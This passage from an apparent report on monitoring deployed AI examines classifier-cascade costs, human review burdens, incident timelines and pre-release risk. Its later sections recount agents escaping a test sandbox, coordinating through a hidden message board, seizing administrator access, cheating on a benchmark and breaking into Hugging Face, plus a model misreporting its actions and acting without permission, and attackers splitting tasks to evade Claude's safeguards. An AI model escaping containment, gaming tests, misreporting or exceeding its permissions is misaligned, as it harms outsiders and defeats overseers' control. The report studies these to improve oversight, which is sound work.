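where s is the cost of the screening monitor, r is the cost of the reviewer, and q is the share of interactions that the screening monitor passes on.

In the example with a million interactions, suppose the screening monitor costs one unit per interaction and the reviewer costs 1,000. Sending everything to the reviewer would cost a billion units. Screening everything costs one million units, and reviewing the 1,009 flagged cases costs about one million more. The cascade is about 500 times cheaper and reaches nearly the same conclusions about the flagged cases.

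The saving is much smaller if the screening monitor is a fairly large model. In one of Anthropic's systems, the screening classifier cost about a third as much as the reviewing one and passed on about 10% of traffic. By the formula, the cascade costs 1/3 + 1/10, or about 43% of the cost of running the reviewer on everything. The screening classifier accounts for about 77% of that, so making the reviewer cheaper would hardly help. In their final system, Cunningham and colleagues instead used a linear probe for screening and combined a probe with a classifier for reviewing. These changes cut the cost by a further factor of eight.

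These savings started from the system in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), which used separate classifiers for users' requests and the model's answers. Its successor, the exchange classifier, evaluates each answer together with the request that prompted it. The table lists the published costs.

| Monitoring system | Reported cost |
|---|---|
| Anthropic, separate classifiers (2025) | 23.7% on top of the cost of running the model |
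| Anthropic, exchange classifier | About 50% more than the separate classifiers |
| Anthropic, two classifiers in a cascade | 5.4 times less than the exchange classifier |
| Anthropic, cascade with probes | Over 40 times less than the exchange classifier |
| Google DeepMind, language model on all inputs | Up to the cost of the monitored model itself |
| Google DeepMind, probe alone | Over 10,000 times less than a language-model monitor |
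| Google DeepMind, probe and Gemini 2.5 Flash in a cascade | About one-fiftieth of using Gemini 2.5 Flash on everything |

Cascading produced only part of Anthropic's savings. A factor of three in the 5.4-fold saving came from a newer reviewing classifier with more efficient software. If the 23.7% overhead is a fair baseline, the final system would add a little under 1% to the cost of running the model. This estimate is rough because Anthropic changed both the classifiers and the models they protected between experiments.

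Anthropic also reduced interruptions. The 2025 classifiers increased refusals by 0.38 percentage points in a sample of 5,000 conversations. The system with probes flagged 0.05% of real traffic in a trial where it ran without blocking anything. For a service with a billion exchanges a day, this would reduce daily flags from 3.8 million to 500,000. If nearly all users are harmless, most of those 500,000 would still be false alarms.

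Google DeepMind's cascade uses probes that Kramár and colleagues trained to recognise requests for help with cyberattacks. The system lets a request through if the probe's score is very low and flags it if the score is very high. It sends only the cases in between to a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash. With about 8% of requests sent to Gemini, the cascade made fewer errors than either the probe or Gemini alone, though the margin of uncertainty was wide. The researchers gave false alarms the most weight when they chose the thresholds, because requests for help with an attack look very similar to ordinary defensive security work.

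A probe that is cheap to run can still be expensive to develop. The Google team's probes, trained on short prompts, worked badly on long ones, and training on long prompts would have cost more than ten times as much. The team redesigned the probes to handle long prompts without that training, and Google has since used the findings to deploy probes in Gemini. The team only partly solved the problems caused by other changes in the inputs, such as conversations with several turns.

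These figures are for filters that look for dangerous requests and answers. Monitoring agents may cost more, because finding misconduct can require a model to read hours of an agent's work and reason about what the user intended. Rao and colleagues report that participants in the NIST workshops singled out long agent tasks as a strain on resources.

### What monitoring costs in people

Human time is usually the scarcest resource in the pipeline. If a person needs ten minutes to judge each flag, the 1,009 flags from the single monitor would take 168 hours, or about a month of one person's work. The 19 left after the second stage would take about three hours. A service with a billion interactions a day would have 1,000 times as many flags. Even with both stages, it would need nearly 390 people working eight-hour shifts every day to review them. The company could automate its response to minor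 cases, but it would then also act automatically on mistaken flags.

Fast review raises the cost further, because a promise to review serious cases within 30 minutes at any hour requires someone to be on duty all the time. A week has 168 hours, so filling one post takes more than four full-time employees, before allowing for holidays and illness.

Frequent false alarms also make people worse at reviewing flags, a problem known as alert fatigue. Someone who has dismissed 100 flags in a row has good reason to expect the next one to be false too. The nurses at Michigan complained of too many false alarms from the sepsis model during the pandemic. If tired reviewers wrongly dismissed a third of the true flags in the two-stage example, they would catch about 6 bad interactions instead of about 9, even though the software was working as well as before.

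When a flag turns out to be real, an investigation follows, and the records can be enormous. *Transect* (Pilditch, Voudouris and colleagues, 2026) describes agents' transcripts that run to hundreds of pages, and one test of AI research skills that generated almost 13 million tokens. At three-quarters of a word per token and 250 words a minute, reading that much would take about 650 hours, or 16 working weeks. The paper's software uses language models to label the phases of an agent's work and arranges them on a timeline, where a reviewer can trace each label back to the original text. Being able to check the labels matters because investigators who choose different models or settings can interpret the same run differently.

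METR's investigation of a July 2026 incident, in which OpenAI's agents broke into the AI-hosting company Hugging Face, gives an idea of the cost. *How reliably can AI audit AI?* (Hall and Thompson, 2026) reports that the agents left about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long, and about 1.2 million file fragments on a message board. METR's small team used AI to analyse them and spent roughly $400,000 on access to the models, or about $300 per transcript, excluding salaries. The team also had to ask OpenAI to raise its usage limit from 40 million to 400 million tokens a minute. It could not be sure that the models were describing the other agents' behaviour correctly, so their analysis needed checking.

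Few people are qualified to do this work. Participants in the NIST workshops said it was hard both to hire experts and to train existing staff. One warned that an organisation without enough expertise could have "blind spots and overconfidence", because nobody there would know what it was failing to monitor.

### Slower signals

Some failures do not look wrong in any single session. A chatbot may flatter its users, or give plausible advice that turns out badly a month later, without triggering an alert. To find these failures, developers rely on user reports, surveys, field studies and analysis of how large groups of people use the system.

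User reports are cheap to collect, but their number depends on users' willingness to complain as well as on how many problems occur. Rao and colleagues cite research showing that people may not report a problem if reporting is too much trouble or they don't know they can. Pop-up surveys have a similar weakness. One workshop participant expected most users to ignore them and the unhappy ones to answer.

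The resulting error can be large. Suppose 5,000 of a service's 100,000 users are dissatisfied, and 10% of them answer a survey, compared with 1% of satisfied users. The company receives answers from 500 dissatisfied users and 950 satisfied ones, so dissatisfied users make up 34% of respondents but only 5% of all users. The company can still learn from the survey what people dislike, but it can't tell how many users dislike it unless it knows how the people who answered differ from those who didn't.

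OpenAI has tried to avoid the need for a survey by having reasoning models search real conversations for users' reactions to failures and try to diagnose what went wrong. The method relies on people reacting, sometimes unconsciously, when a model fails to help them. They might rephrase a question several times, or correct a detail and then give up. OpenAI found that this could reveal misbehaviour that users had not recognised, including kinds that nobody had thought to test for. It probably works less well when a wrong answer fully satisfies the user, because there may be no reaction to detect.

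A field study can follow what happens after the conversation ends. Researchers might sit with doctors who use a chatbot and record whether the doctors follow its advice, how often they check it and what happens to the patients. This can show that a system caused or prevented harm, which a transcript usually can't. But field studies are slow. One NIST participant complained that an organisation could take months to approve even a study exempt from full ethical review. By then, the developer might have replaced the model.

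Aggregate usage analysis groups many conversations by topic or behaviour and counts them. It could show a company that thousands of people are using its office assistant for medical advice, or that many of its users are children. Either finding would change how much a given error matters. The analysis doesn't show why people behave as they do. Rao and colleagues note that Clio, Anthropic's tool for this kind of analysis, cannot definitively establish a user's intentions. Clio's developers also caution that usage patterns on one AI system may not hold for another.

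### What NIST found missing

Rao and colleagues sort the monitoring of deployed systems into six categories. The right-hand column gives one of the difficulties they found in each.

| Category | Question | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Does the system still work as intended? | Developers often lack correct answers to compare with its outputs |
| Operational | Is the service consistent across its infrastructure? | Logs are scattered across many machines |
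| Human factors | Is the system transparent to people, and are its outputs good? | Researchers know little about how people and AI systems influence each other over time |
| Security | Is the system secure against attacks and misuse? | Deceptive behaviour is hard to detect |
| Compliance | Does the system follow laws and other rules? | Many organisations do not track breaches of their terms of service |
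| Large-scale impacts | Does the system promote human flourishing? | Harm spread across thousands of people may be invisible in each individual case |

OpenAI's layered system mainly covers security and functionality, so a company could run it perfectly and still not know whether its chatbot was making lonely people lonelier. Rao and colleagues found that security made up a larger share of the papers they reviewed than of the comments at the workshops, while human factors made up a smaller share. They suggest that researchers may have given human factors less attention than practitioners need.

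The main gap in methods is a lack of trusted standards. Participants said that it was often unclear what to monitor, how to do it and what to do after finding an anomaly. This is partly because different products need different measures. For example, the share of programs that run correctly is a useful measure for a coding assistant but not for a therapy chatbot. One participant said that these differences had prevented their organisation from building a common monitoring platform. Participants also worried about the "streetlight effect", in which people measure whatever they already have data on, and about measures that lose their value once staff have a target to meet.

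Even with better methods, no single organisation would see the whole system. For example, a hospital might buy an appointment assistant from a software company that rents its model from a frontier developer. The developer knows how it trained the model, the software company knows what instructions it added, and the hospital knows which patients missed their appointments. The developer may not learn about a failure unless the other two look for it and pass on what they find. Contracts and privacy law may restrict what they share. The hospital may also not know which AI tools its staff use, since some staff may use personal accounts.

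Sharing information about incidents across the industry is no easier. Several public databases collect reports, but each has its own criteria, and participants said that the contents depended heavily on news coverage. Some participants did not know whether to report a model's bad behaviour in the same place as an ordinary software vulnerability. Companies also have reasons not to report, because disclosure can help a competitor or a plaintiff. The databases are therefore useful for learning what can go wrong but a poor basis for estimating how often it does.

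### Who pays

The developer or the business that deploys a model usually pays for monitoring, but much of the benefit goes to other people. If Heron leaks a customer database, the customers suffer even though they never chose Heron or decided how closely to watch it. One participant in the NIST workshops said companies lacked requirements or incentives to worry about this kind of harm. Another said developers had little reason to build monitoring features unless their own customers would pay extra for them.

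A company that checks every action before an agent takes it will have a slower and more expensive product than a rival that checks nothing, and buyers will notice this long before they notice a rare failure. Rao and colleagues cite a prediction that developers may have to accept a "monitorability tax" on agents, by deploying a slightly less capable model or spending more to run it, so that its behaviour can still be monitored. Developers that accept this tax will be at a disadvantage unless customers or regulators demand the same from every developer.

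## How quickly have failures in public use been noticed and fixed?

OpenAI's internal monitoring was designed to get serious cases to a person within 30 minutes. Five well-documented public failures since April 2025 took much longer to fix, between 16 hours and 34 days where the starting date is known. Only one of the five, an espionage campaign, was clearly caught by the developer's own monitoring before users complained. The table lists each fault separately.

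| Failure | Began | Who noticed first | Repaired or contained | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT flatters its users | 24 April 2025 | Users, and OpenAI staff following their feedback | 28–29 April 2025 | 5 days |
| Grok posts extremist content | 7 July 2025 | Probably users, since the posts were public | 8 July 2025 | 16 hours |
| Claude requests go to the wrong servers | 5 August 2025 | Users | 4 September 2025 | 30 days |
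| Claude inserts stray characters | 25 August 2025 | Users | 2 September 2025 | 8 days |
| Claude discards likely words | 25 or 26 August 2025 | Users | 4–12 September 2025 | 9–18 days |
| Spies use Claude Code to attack networks | Not published | Anthropic, in mid-September 2025 | Over the next ten days | Unknown |
| Claude Code reasons less by default | 4 March 2026 | Users | 7 April 2026 | 34 days |
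| Claude Code forgets its reasoning | 26 March 2026 | Users | 10 April 2026 | 15 days |
| Claude Code gets an instruction to be too brief | 16 April 2026 | Anthropic, while investigating complaints | 20 April 2026 | 4 days |

### Faults that show in a single reply

Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, answers people publicly on the social network X. At about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July 2025, an update to the code surrounding Grok restored discarded instructions, according to the xAI statement in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*. Grok posted antisemitic comments and invoked Hitler. The update was live for 16 hours before xAI disabled the chatbot. The company later removed the old code and published Grok's new instructions.

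The cause of Grok's offensive posts is less clear than their timing. Musk said Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts", which left it open to manipulation. Czopek (2025), in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*, points to an earlier instruction from xAI, given over the 4 July weekend, to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect". The instruction was public, so outsiders could have read it before the worst posts appeared, though few would have predicted the result from one sentence.

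OpenAI's flattering version of ChatGPT is better documented, because the company described what its tests had shown. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that an update to the GPT-4o model combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone. One added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. People sometimes prefer answers that agree with them, and OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had limited flattery.

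Before the launch, OpenAI's fixed tests generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. No launch test measured sycophancy, but some of the experts who talk to each model before release said that this one felt slightly off. OpenAI launched the new version because of the good results, a decision it later described as "the wrong call".

OpenAI began rolling out the ChatGPT update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. According to VentureBeat (2025), there were soon widespread reports that ChatGPT was supporting delusions and destructive ideas. By Sunday OpenAI had concluded that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and started a rollback on Monday, which took about 24 hours because the company wanted to avoid causing new problems.

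A rollback can't reverse what people did on the model's advice. In describing the fault, OpenAI said the model had fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions, but did not estimate how many people acted on such replies.

Faults that anyone can see aren't always fixed quickly. Around the end of 2025, people used Grok to make sexualised images of real people. According to Computer Weekly, the research group AI Forensics studied 50,000 posts mentioning Grok from 25 December to 1 January and found that 53% of the images showed people in "minimal attire". Ofcom (2026), the UK's online safety regulator, contacted X on 5 January and opened a formal investigation a week later. On 15 January, Ofcom noted that X said it had introduced measures to stop the Grok account from making intimate images of people. By then the images had been circulating publicly for at least two weeks, so slow detection can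 hardly explain the delay.

### Faults that look like bad luck

The faults in Anthropic's service in August 2025 were harder to recognise, because a working model also sometimes gives poor answers. From 5 August, some requests to its Claude Sonnet 4 model went to servers configured for much longer inputs. This affected about 0.8% of the model's requests, according to an online summary of Anthropic's technical account, *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (McAllister, 2025). On 29 August, a routine change in how Anthropic distributed its traffic made the fault far more common. In the worst hour, on 31 August, it affected 16% of the model's requests.

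The bad answers were also unevenly spread. Once a request had gone to the wrong server, the user's later messages were likely to go there too, so some users could get bad answers repeatedly while others noticed nothing. About 30% of people using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had at least one message misrouted.

Two more faults began on 25 or 26 August. One occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers. The other sometimes made the software discard the most likely next word. A workaround from December 2024 had been hiding the second fault until August, when engineers removed the workaround because they thought they had fixed the underlying cause.

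Three faults produced different symptoms on different hardware, so users' complaints seemed to contradict one another. Complaints rose sharply on 29 August, but Anthropic's staff did not immediately connect them with the traffic change. The company's tests missed the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake, according to passages Willison (2025) quotes in *Anthropic: A postmortem of three recent issues*. Privacy controls also limited engineers' access to conversations that users had not submitted as feedback.

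On 9 September, 35 days after the first fault began, Anthropic confirmed two of the bugs in a notice on its status page, *Model output quality* (2025), and credited detailed reports from users with helping to isolate them. It closed the incident on 17 September. The company promised more sensitive tests, including some that would run continuously on the live service. In InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025), the programmer Mike Hearn objects that Anthropic's response relied on evaluating the model's answers when the company also seemed to lack ordinary unit tests, which check one piece of code at a time.

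Six months later, users were again the first to notice a decline in quality. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces it to three changes in March and April 2026. The first reduced how much Claude Code reasoned by default, because long pauses had made it seem frozen. In internal tests, this had made results slightly less intelligent but waits much shorter, and Anthropic accepted the tradeoff. Users objected, and the company reversed the change after 34 days.

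The second change contained a bug. Anthropic meant to delete Claude's old reasoning once, when someone returned to a session after more than an hour, but the software kept deleting it at every turn. Claude continued working but lost track of why it had made its earlier choices. The faulty code passed human and automated reviews and several kinds of software test, and Anthropic's own staff used it without catching the bug. The bug appeared only in sessions that had been idle, and two unrelated experiments made it harder to reproduce. Anthropic took more than a week to find and confirm the cause.

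The third was an instruction to keep most final answers to 100 words or fewer. Several weeks of testing had revealed no problem. When Anthropic later removed lines from the instructions one at a time and ran a broader set of tests, one test showed a 3% drop in performance.

A drop of that size is hard to distinguish from chance. Suppose it meant that Claude Code's success rate fell from 60% to 57%. CUSUM, the running score used to detect a rise in failures, would need about 7,400 graded tasks to raise an alarm at a threshold of one million. A programmer who gives the agent ten tasks a day would take two years to reach that number. Anthropic had begun investigating complaints in early March, but at first could not distinguish them from normal variation in feedback.

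Some users measured failures themselves. According to InfoQ (2026), Stella Laurenzo analysed 6,852 Claude Code session files containing 234,760 tool calls and found that Claude had shifted from researching a problem before editing code to editing first. Anthropic's account describes similar symptoms but does not confirm every claim in her analysis.

The checks that Anthropic promised in 2025 may still have helped. In 2026 the company could immediately confirm that its API and the systems that run the model, where the 2025 faults had occurred, were unaffected. The new faults were in the product built on top of those systems. The remaining harm was mostly wasted work. The memory bug probably also used up customers' allowances faster than expected, and Anthropic reset the limits for all subscribers on 23 April.

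A better review might have caught that bug before it reached users. When Anthropic later gave Claude Opus 4.7 the faulty code and the related code needed for context, the model found the error, while Opus 4.6 did not. But Anthropic released Opus 4.7 three weeks after the bug, so it still depended on customer complaints to find problems that its tools could not yet find reliably.

### An attack made of innocent-looking tasks

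The espionage campaign is the strongest evidence that a developer's own monitoring can catch misuse. In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected a group using Claude Code to attack about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies. The group broke into a few of them. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the operation to a Chinese state-sponsored group and estimates that the AI did 80% to 90% of the tactical work.

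The attackers told Claude that they worked for legitimate security firms and were testing defences. They also divided each attack into small technical jobs, such as scanning a network or checking a password, which looked legitimate on their own. A monitor that checked one request at a time would have had little evidence of an attack. According to Anthropic, the sustained activity eventually exposed the attackers. At the peak, they sent thousands of requests, often several per second.

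In the ten days after it detected the attackers' campaign, Anthropic banned accounts as it identified them, warned affected organisations and worked with the authorities. It told the public on 13 November, about two months after the detection. Anthropic has not published the campaign's start date, so outsiders can't calculate how long the attackers operated unnoticed. It has said only that their deception worked for long enough to launch the campaign.

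Closing the attackers' accounts did not undo the intrusions. They had already taken data from some targets, and in one attack Claude had created a hidden account for getting back in. Anthropic found evidence that the group had passed lasting access to other teams. A rollback can return a chatbot's manner to normal within a day, but each victim of a break-in has to find and remove the intruders from its own network.

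### What developers knew before release

Developers had some warning in two of the cases. OpenAI's expert testers were uneasy about GPT-4o, and Anthropic's tests had shown that less reasoning would slightly reduce Claude Code's intelligence. Both developers gave more weight to other considerations. Wider testing would not have stopped either change unless someone had also been willing to act on the results.

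After the rollback, OpenAI committed to blocking a launch over hallucination, deception or problems with a model's personality, even when the only evidence is qualitative. Until then, it had used its tests for hallucination and deception mostly to track progress, and the results had not directly blocked launches.

Hindsight can make the original decision look worse than it was. Expert testers may often feel that a new model is slightly off when it is actually fine. OpenAI has not published how often this happens, so nobody outside the company can tell how many harmless updates it would delay by always following the testers' instincts.

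The small size of the changes may matter more than the overruled warnings. GPT-4o's update was one of a series of revisions to an existing model, and OpenAI did not announce it in advance because it expected the changes to be subtle. Grok's failure came from code surrounding the model, and Anthropic's came from servers, settings and instructions. None of these was the launch of a new frontier model, which would usually get the most demanding tests. The cases show that small updates can do a lot of damage, but they provide little evidence of how well tests for dangerous capabilities work.

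These cases also give only limited evidence about gradual harms. OpenAI already had researchers studying emotional reliance on its models, but their work was not yet part of the launch process. The company said it had only recently recognised how many people used ChatGPT for deeply personal advice. The April update was in use for about five days, too short a time to show whether dependence takes months to develop or how long a developer would take to notice it.

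There is still some reason to expect slower detection when a failure develops gradually. OpenAI had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for a while before the update, and a sudden, obvious increase led to the rollback. If a chatbot becomes slightly more flattering each month, users have no clear before and after to compare, and those who have come to depend on it may not see anything to complain about. Anthropic's routing fault, although technical, followed a similar course. It lasted 24 days at a low level, and complaints rose sharply only when it became much more common.

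### What incident databases count

Public incident databases cover far more than five cases. Anyone can submit news articles and other public reports to the AI Incident Database, and its editors group those about the same event into one incident. The OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation, runs a monitor that uses software to find incidents in news stories. An event usually has to attract attention before it appears in either one.

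Grok's posts met that condition within hours because they appeared on a social network many journalists read. The espionage campaign was more serious, but the public learned of it only when Anthropic chose to publish. If the company had banned the accounts and kept quiet, there might be no record of it.

The number of entries also doesn't measure harm. A database could give one entry each to a routing fault that reached almost a third of Claude Code's users and a single bad answer that made the news. And the number can rise without AI systems becoming less safe. Suppose 1,000 serious failures happen every year, and the press reports 2% of them in the first year and 6% in the second. The database would grow by 20 entries and then by 60, so failures would seem to have tripled. Heavier use also raises the number, even if the failure rate stays the same.

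There seems to be no reliable estimate of how many AI failures go unreported, but medicine has better figures for drug side effects. Hazell and Shakir (2006), in *Under-Reporting of Adverse Drug Reactions*, reviewed 37 studies and found a median under-reporting rate of 94%. That percentage can't be applied to chatbots, but it shows how much a reporting system can miss even when doctors know which drug a patient took and where to send the report.

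Some kinds of failure will be missing from reports more often than others. Users have little reason to report a fault they can't see, such as calculator hacking, in which the answer may be correct and only the supposed web search is false. A shortage of reports about one kind of harm could therefore mean that it is rare or that nobody is looking for it. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) similarly cautions that an area where its survey found few open problems may be one that researchers have not explored enough to describe.

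### The failures that tests stopped

The five cases do not show whether release tests work badly or whether safety depends mainly on users, because every failure in public use has, by definition, got past whatever checks came before it. Suppose one company's tests stop 90 of 100 serious faults and another's stop 10 of 20. Ten faults reach the public at each company, so their public records look the same, although the first company's tests catch 90% of faults and the second's only 50%.

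The public rarely learns when a pre-release test has worked. One exception came in September 2026, when OpenAI cancelled the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. *OpenAI Cancels Release of GPT-6.1 Astra Because It 'Regressed' on Safety* (Pearl, 2026) relays a Wall Street Journal report that the model had regressed, was not always honest about which actions it had taken, and went ahead with tasks without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools when this might be unsafe. After the GPT-4o rollback, OpenAI had promised to treat deception, among other behaviours, as grounds for blocking a launch.

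Even this case can't show how much harm the decision prevented. The model had also improved by becoming less lazy. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, described a trade-off between keeping a model within its instructions and getting it to persist on difficult tasks. Users might have had files deleted and been falsely told that work was finished, or they might have found the model more useful than the one they had.

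The table of repair times includes only faults that someone noticed, so it leaves out the slowest cases and makes detection look faster than it is. It also over-represents companies that explain their mistakes. Anthropic accounts for three of the five cases, but that may reflect its detailed public reports more than the quality of its products.

A fair comparison would need information that developers do not routinely publish, including how many releases they delayed or cancelled, what fault they found each time, and how many of the faults they later found in use had been visible in earlier tests. It would also need an estimate of how often the tests raised false alarms.

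## What if the harm comes before public release?

The failures of ChatGPT, Grok and Claude in 2025 and 2026 happened in products that people were already using. A model can also cause harm while only its developer has access to it, in which case even a perfect test at public release comes too late. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* made this argument in January 2025, eighteen months before agents that OpenAI was testing broke into another company's systems.

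### Why a model can be dangerous before anyone buys it

Testing before sale suits cars and toys because they mainly endanger the people who use them. A car with bad brakes hurts nobody while it stays in the factory. METR argued that powerful AI is different because a company can put the public at risk just by possessing a model or using it in-house.

Thieves could steal the model's weights (its trained parameters) and use them to do harm. Employees could secretly misuse the model for ideological or practical reasons. The model could also pursue goals that nobody gave it, for example by sabotaging research or copying itself off the company's computers. METR warned that this could happen even during training.

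A developer can end misuse by customers by closing the public service, and misuse by staff by stopping internal use. But once the model's weights exist, someone can steal them even if the company never runs the model again. METR compared this with research on dangerous pathogens, where strict security starts long before anyone uses the results.

METR wanted developers to forecast a model's capabilities before training it, and to test for dangerous capabilities before widespread internal use at the latest. It also called for better security, monitoring of internal use, stronger protection for whistleblowers and more openness about unreleased models. It still considered release tests probably necessary, but not sufficient. Those tests can prevent harm by outside customers.

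Company policies have only partly followed this advice. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* applies to models the company has deployed externally, but it covers internal deployment only "in some cases", where the risk is that a model will get around human oversight.

### How OpenAI's tests led to a break-in

In July 2026 OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit flaws in software. Agents taking the test escaped their sealed environment and broke into the AI-hosting company Hugging Face. They ran code on 41 of its data-processing servers, accessed a limited amount of internal data and downloaded four private collections of code.

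Most of the activity came from a research model, and a smaller part came from GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI never intended to release the research model, so no release test would have covered it.

The timeline below comes mainly from OpenAI's August technical report and *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026). The date Hugging Face cut off the agents comes from Hugging Face's own account, as the blogger Philipp Dubach relays it.

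| Date in 2026 | What happened | Response |
|---|---|---|
| 8–13 May | During training, one agent tries and fails to reach the internet, and others begin leaving each other notes on a shared internal service | None reported |
| 26 May | Agents reach the internet without permission | An OpenAI team notices at about this time |
| 27 June | A security tool detects agents scanning the internal network | On-call staff trace the activity to a test and advise that it need not stop |
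| 4–5 July | The agents' activity knocks out the shared service, and staff find that agents have taken administrator control of it | OpenAI takes the service offline and revokes the agents' credentials |
| 7–8 July | Cyber tests resume, and agents are back on the internet a day later | None reported |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face | Hugging Face cuts off their access on 13 July |
| 16–17 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack without knowing who was behind it | OpenAI asks, as a customer, whether the attack affected its data |
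| 19 July | A security tool at OpenAI detects unusual use of internal credentials | OpenAI investigates and begins stopping the tests |
| 20–21 July | OpenAI connects its agents with the attack | It tells Hugging Face, then the public |
| 23–29 July | OpenAI finds one more version of the research model still running | It finishes shutting down that family of models |
| 26 August | OpenAI publishes its technical report | METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety group, publish an independent investigation |

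Hugging Face detected and stopped the attack about a week before OpenAI knew that its own agents were responsible. According to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*, Hugging Face had already reported the intrusion to law enforcement.

OpenAI discovered the connection while investigating its own alert. On 20 July its staff found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored on an outside account. When they warned Hugging Face, the company replied that it had already replaced two of those credentials after the attack. Hugging Face had also found the name of an OpenAI server in its own investigation. Without Hugging Face's records, OpenAI might have taken longer to understand what its agents had done.

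### Why the warnings did not stop it

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed several warning signs and failed to act on others. The alert of 27 June, two weeks before the break-in, worked as intended, and the staff who investigated it identified the test responsible. They also found that agents were using the shared service as a message board. But when the service failed a week later, the leaders in charge of the response did not know about the message board or understand its significance. Their team fixed the security flaw it had found, and the tests resumed within two days.

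The decision of 27 June is easier to understand because agents in ExploitGym are supposed to attack software, so an alert about attack-like behaviour can easily look like a false alarm. Staff had to work out whether the agents were attacking the right target, which they could not tell from the alert alone. OpenAI now says that some of the early signals should have triggered an earlier response.

OpenAI also had stronger safeguards than it used in these tests. Its public products have classifiers that block dangerous requests, standing instructions for agents to stay within bounds, and a second model that can review risky actions before an agent takes them. The company left such protections out to measure the most the models could do.

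OpenAI also did not run its chain-of-thought monitors on these tests, although they covered most internal coding and many frontier training runs. This gap is harder to justify because, while a classifier that blocks attacks would spoil a test of hacking ability, a monitor that only reads the agent's reasoning and alerts staff would let the test continue unless they stopped it.

OpenAI has since estimated the effect of the missing safeguards. The instructions and software that surround the public ChatGPT can reduce the models' tendency to attack infrastructure during ExploitGym more than a hundredfold. The company also says that its current chain-of-thought monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in.

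The second estimate may be optimistic, because OpenAI used what it learned from the incident to make its monitors better at recognising this kind of behaviour. Even then, an earlier alert would have helped only if someone had acted on it.

### How the test itself raised the risk

The agents were trying to cheat on the test by looking for solutions to their tasks, which they suspected Hugging Face might hold. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's technical account, told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and had behaved somewhat cautiously.

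Some features that make a capability test thorough also made this test more dangerous. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, and none of OpenAI's models had solved 198 of them. Those 198 tasks made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Agents that OpenAI allowed to reason for longer were more likely to join in. When agents could not solve a task, they often turned to riskier methods instead of giving up.

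The message board also made the runs no longer independent. Normally, if one agent in a thousand finds a way out of its environment, the other 999 remain inside. Here, one agent could post what it had found for the rest to use. Some agents recognised that the activity was unauthorised and refused to take part, but this did little to contain the others. Estimates of how often a rare failure will occur usually assume that runs are independent, so they can badly underestimate the danger when agents find a way to communicate.

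Most of the agents had already found the correct answer by cheating before they attacked Hugging Face. They had read about ExploitGym online and believed that the grader would also check how they found the answer, so they kept looking for the intended solution. OpenAI's version of the grader did not check this, and the attack did not improve their scores.

### What the incident adds to METR's argument

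The incident is strong evidence for one part of METR's argument, that a model can harm outsiders through its own actions before release. It does not show how likely theft or misuse by employees is. The damage was limited. OpenAI says its own customers' data was unaffected, and the agents were looking for test answers instead of trying to cause harm. A model with the same abilities and a more dangerous goal could have used administrator access to do much more damage.

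Testing earlier, as METR advises, would give developers more warning of dangerous capabilities, but it would also mean running unfinished models on hacking tasks with some safeguards removed. OpenAI was doing this when the agents escaped. Requiring a check before staff could use the model would not have prevented the incident, because the model was still in training and evaluation. METR's other recommendation, to monitor models inside the company, suits this case better.

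### Monitoring the tests

UK AISI also lost control of a test when agents in its cyber challenge acted against real people and organisations. Dubach writes in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* that OpenAI said this was separate from the Hugging Face incident. In October, UK AISI published an analysis of why Anthropic's Mythos 5 had pursued an unsanctioned supply-chain attack (an attack on people through software they rely on).

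AISI had let its agents use the internet, while OpenAI had tried to keep its agents off it. Switching off internet access therefore reduces the risk of such an incident, but tests still need real-time monitoring, which AISI has since added.

OpenAI now requires chain-of-thought monitoring whenever a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools during reinforcement learning or evaluation. For models in the Astra class, it requires monitoring for all tool use. The company is also writing clearer rules about which teams must respond to an alert, who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it.

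Under the new rules, staff are expected to pause an activity if they receive one of the most severe alerts and cannot confirm within 30 minutes that it is false. This may be the most important change, because in June staff were unsure about a suspicious test and let it continue. The change will also interrupt more harmless tests.

OpenAI's target allows another 30 minutes for notifying staff, so an agent could still have an hour to act before staff are notified. Dubach reports that Hugging Face counted 17,613 actions between early on 9 July and 13 July, when it cut the agents off. That averages roughly 150 to 190 an hour, and the agents may have worked much faster at times.

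According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, a central system can now stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. At the average rate in July, the agents would take only about two more actions in that time. Most of the delay would come from noticing the problem and deciding what to do, so OpenAI also wants severe alerts to trigger a shutdown without waiting for a person.

### More gates on the way to release

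After the July incident, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for deployment. In late August its largest planned run was still on hold while staff tested smaller ones. The company said this had caused significant cost and delay.

A second pause followed within a month. *Managing frontier AI risk* reports that OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited internet access. The tighter controls introduced in August had evidently not blocked every way for a model to reach the internet. OpenAI now trains its frontier models without live internet access.

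The company is also introducing safety cases for frontier training runs. It requires one review before a model moves from research to staff use and another before release. It is setting thresholds for misbehavior during training, which determine whether staff must contain the model immediately, correct it while the run continues or fix the problem before the next run.

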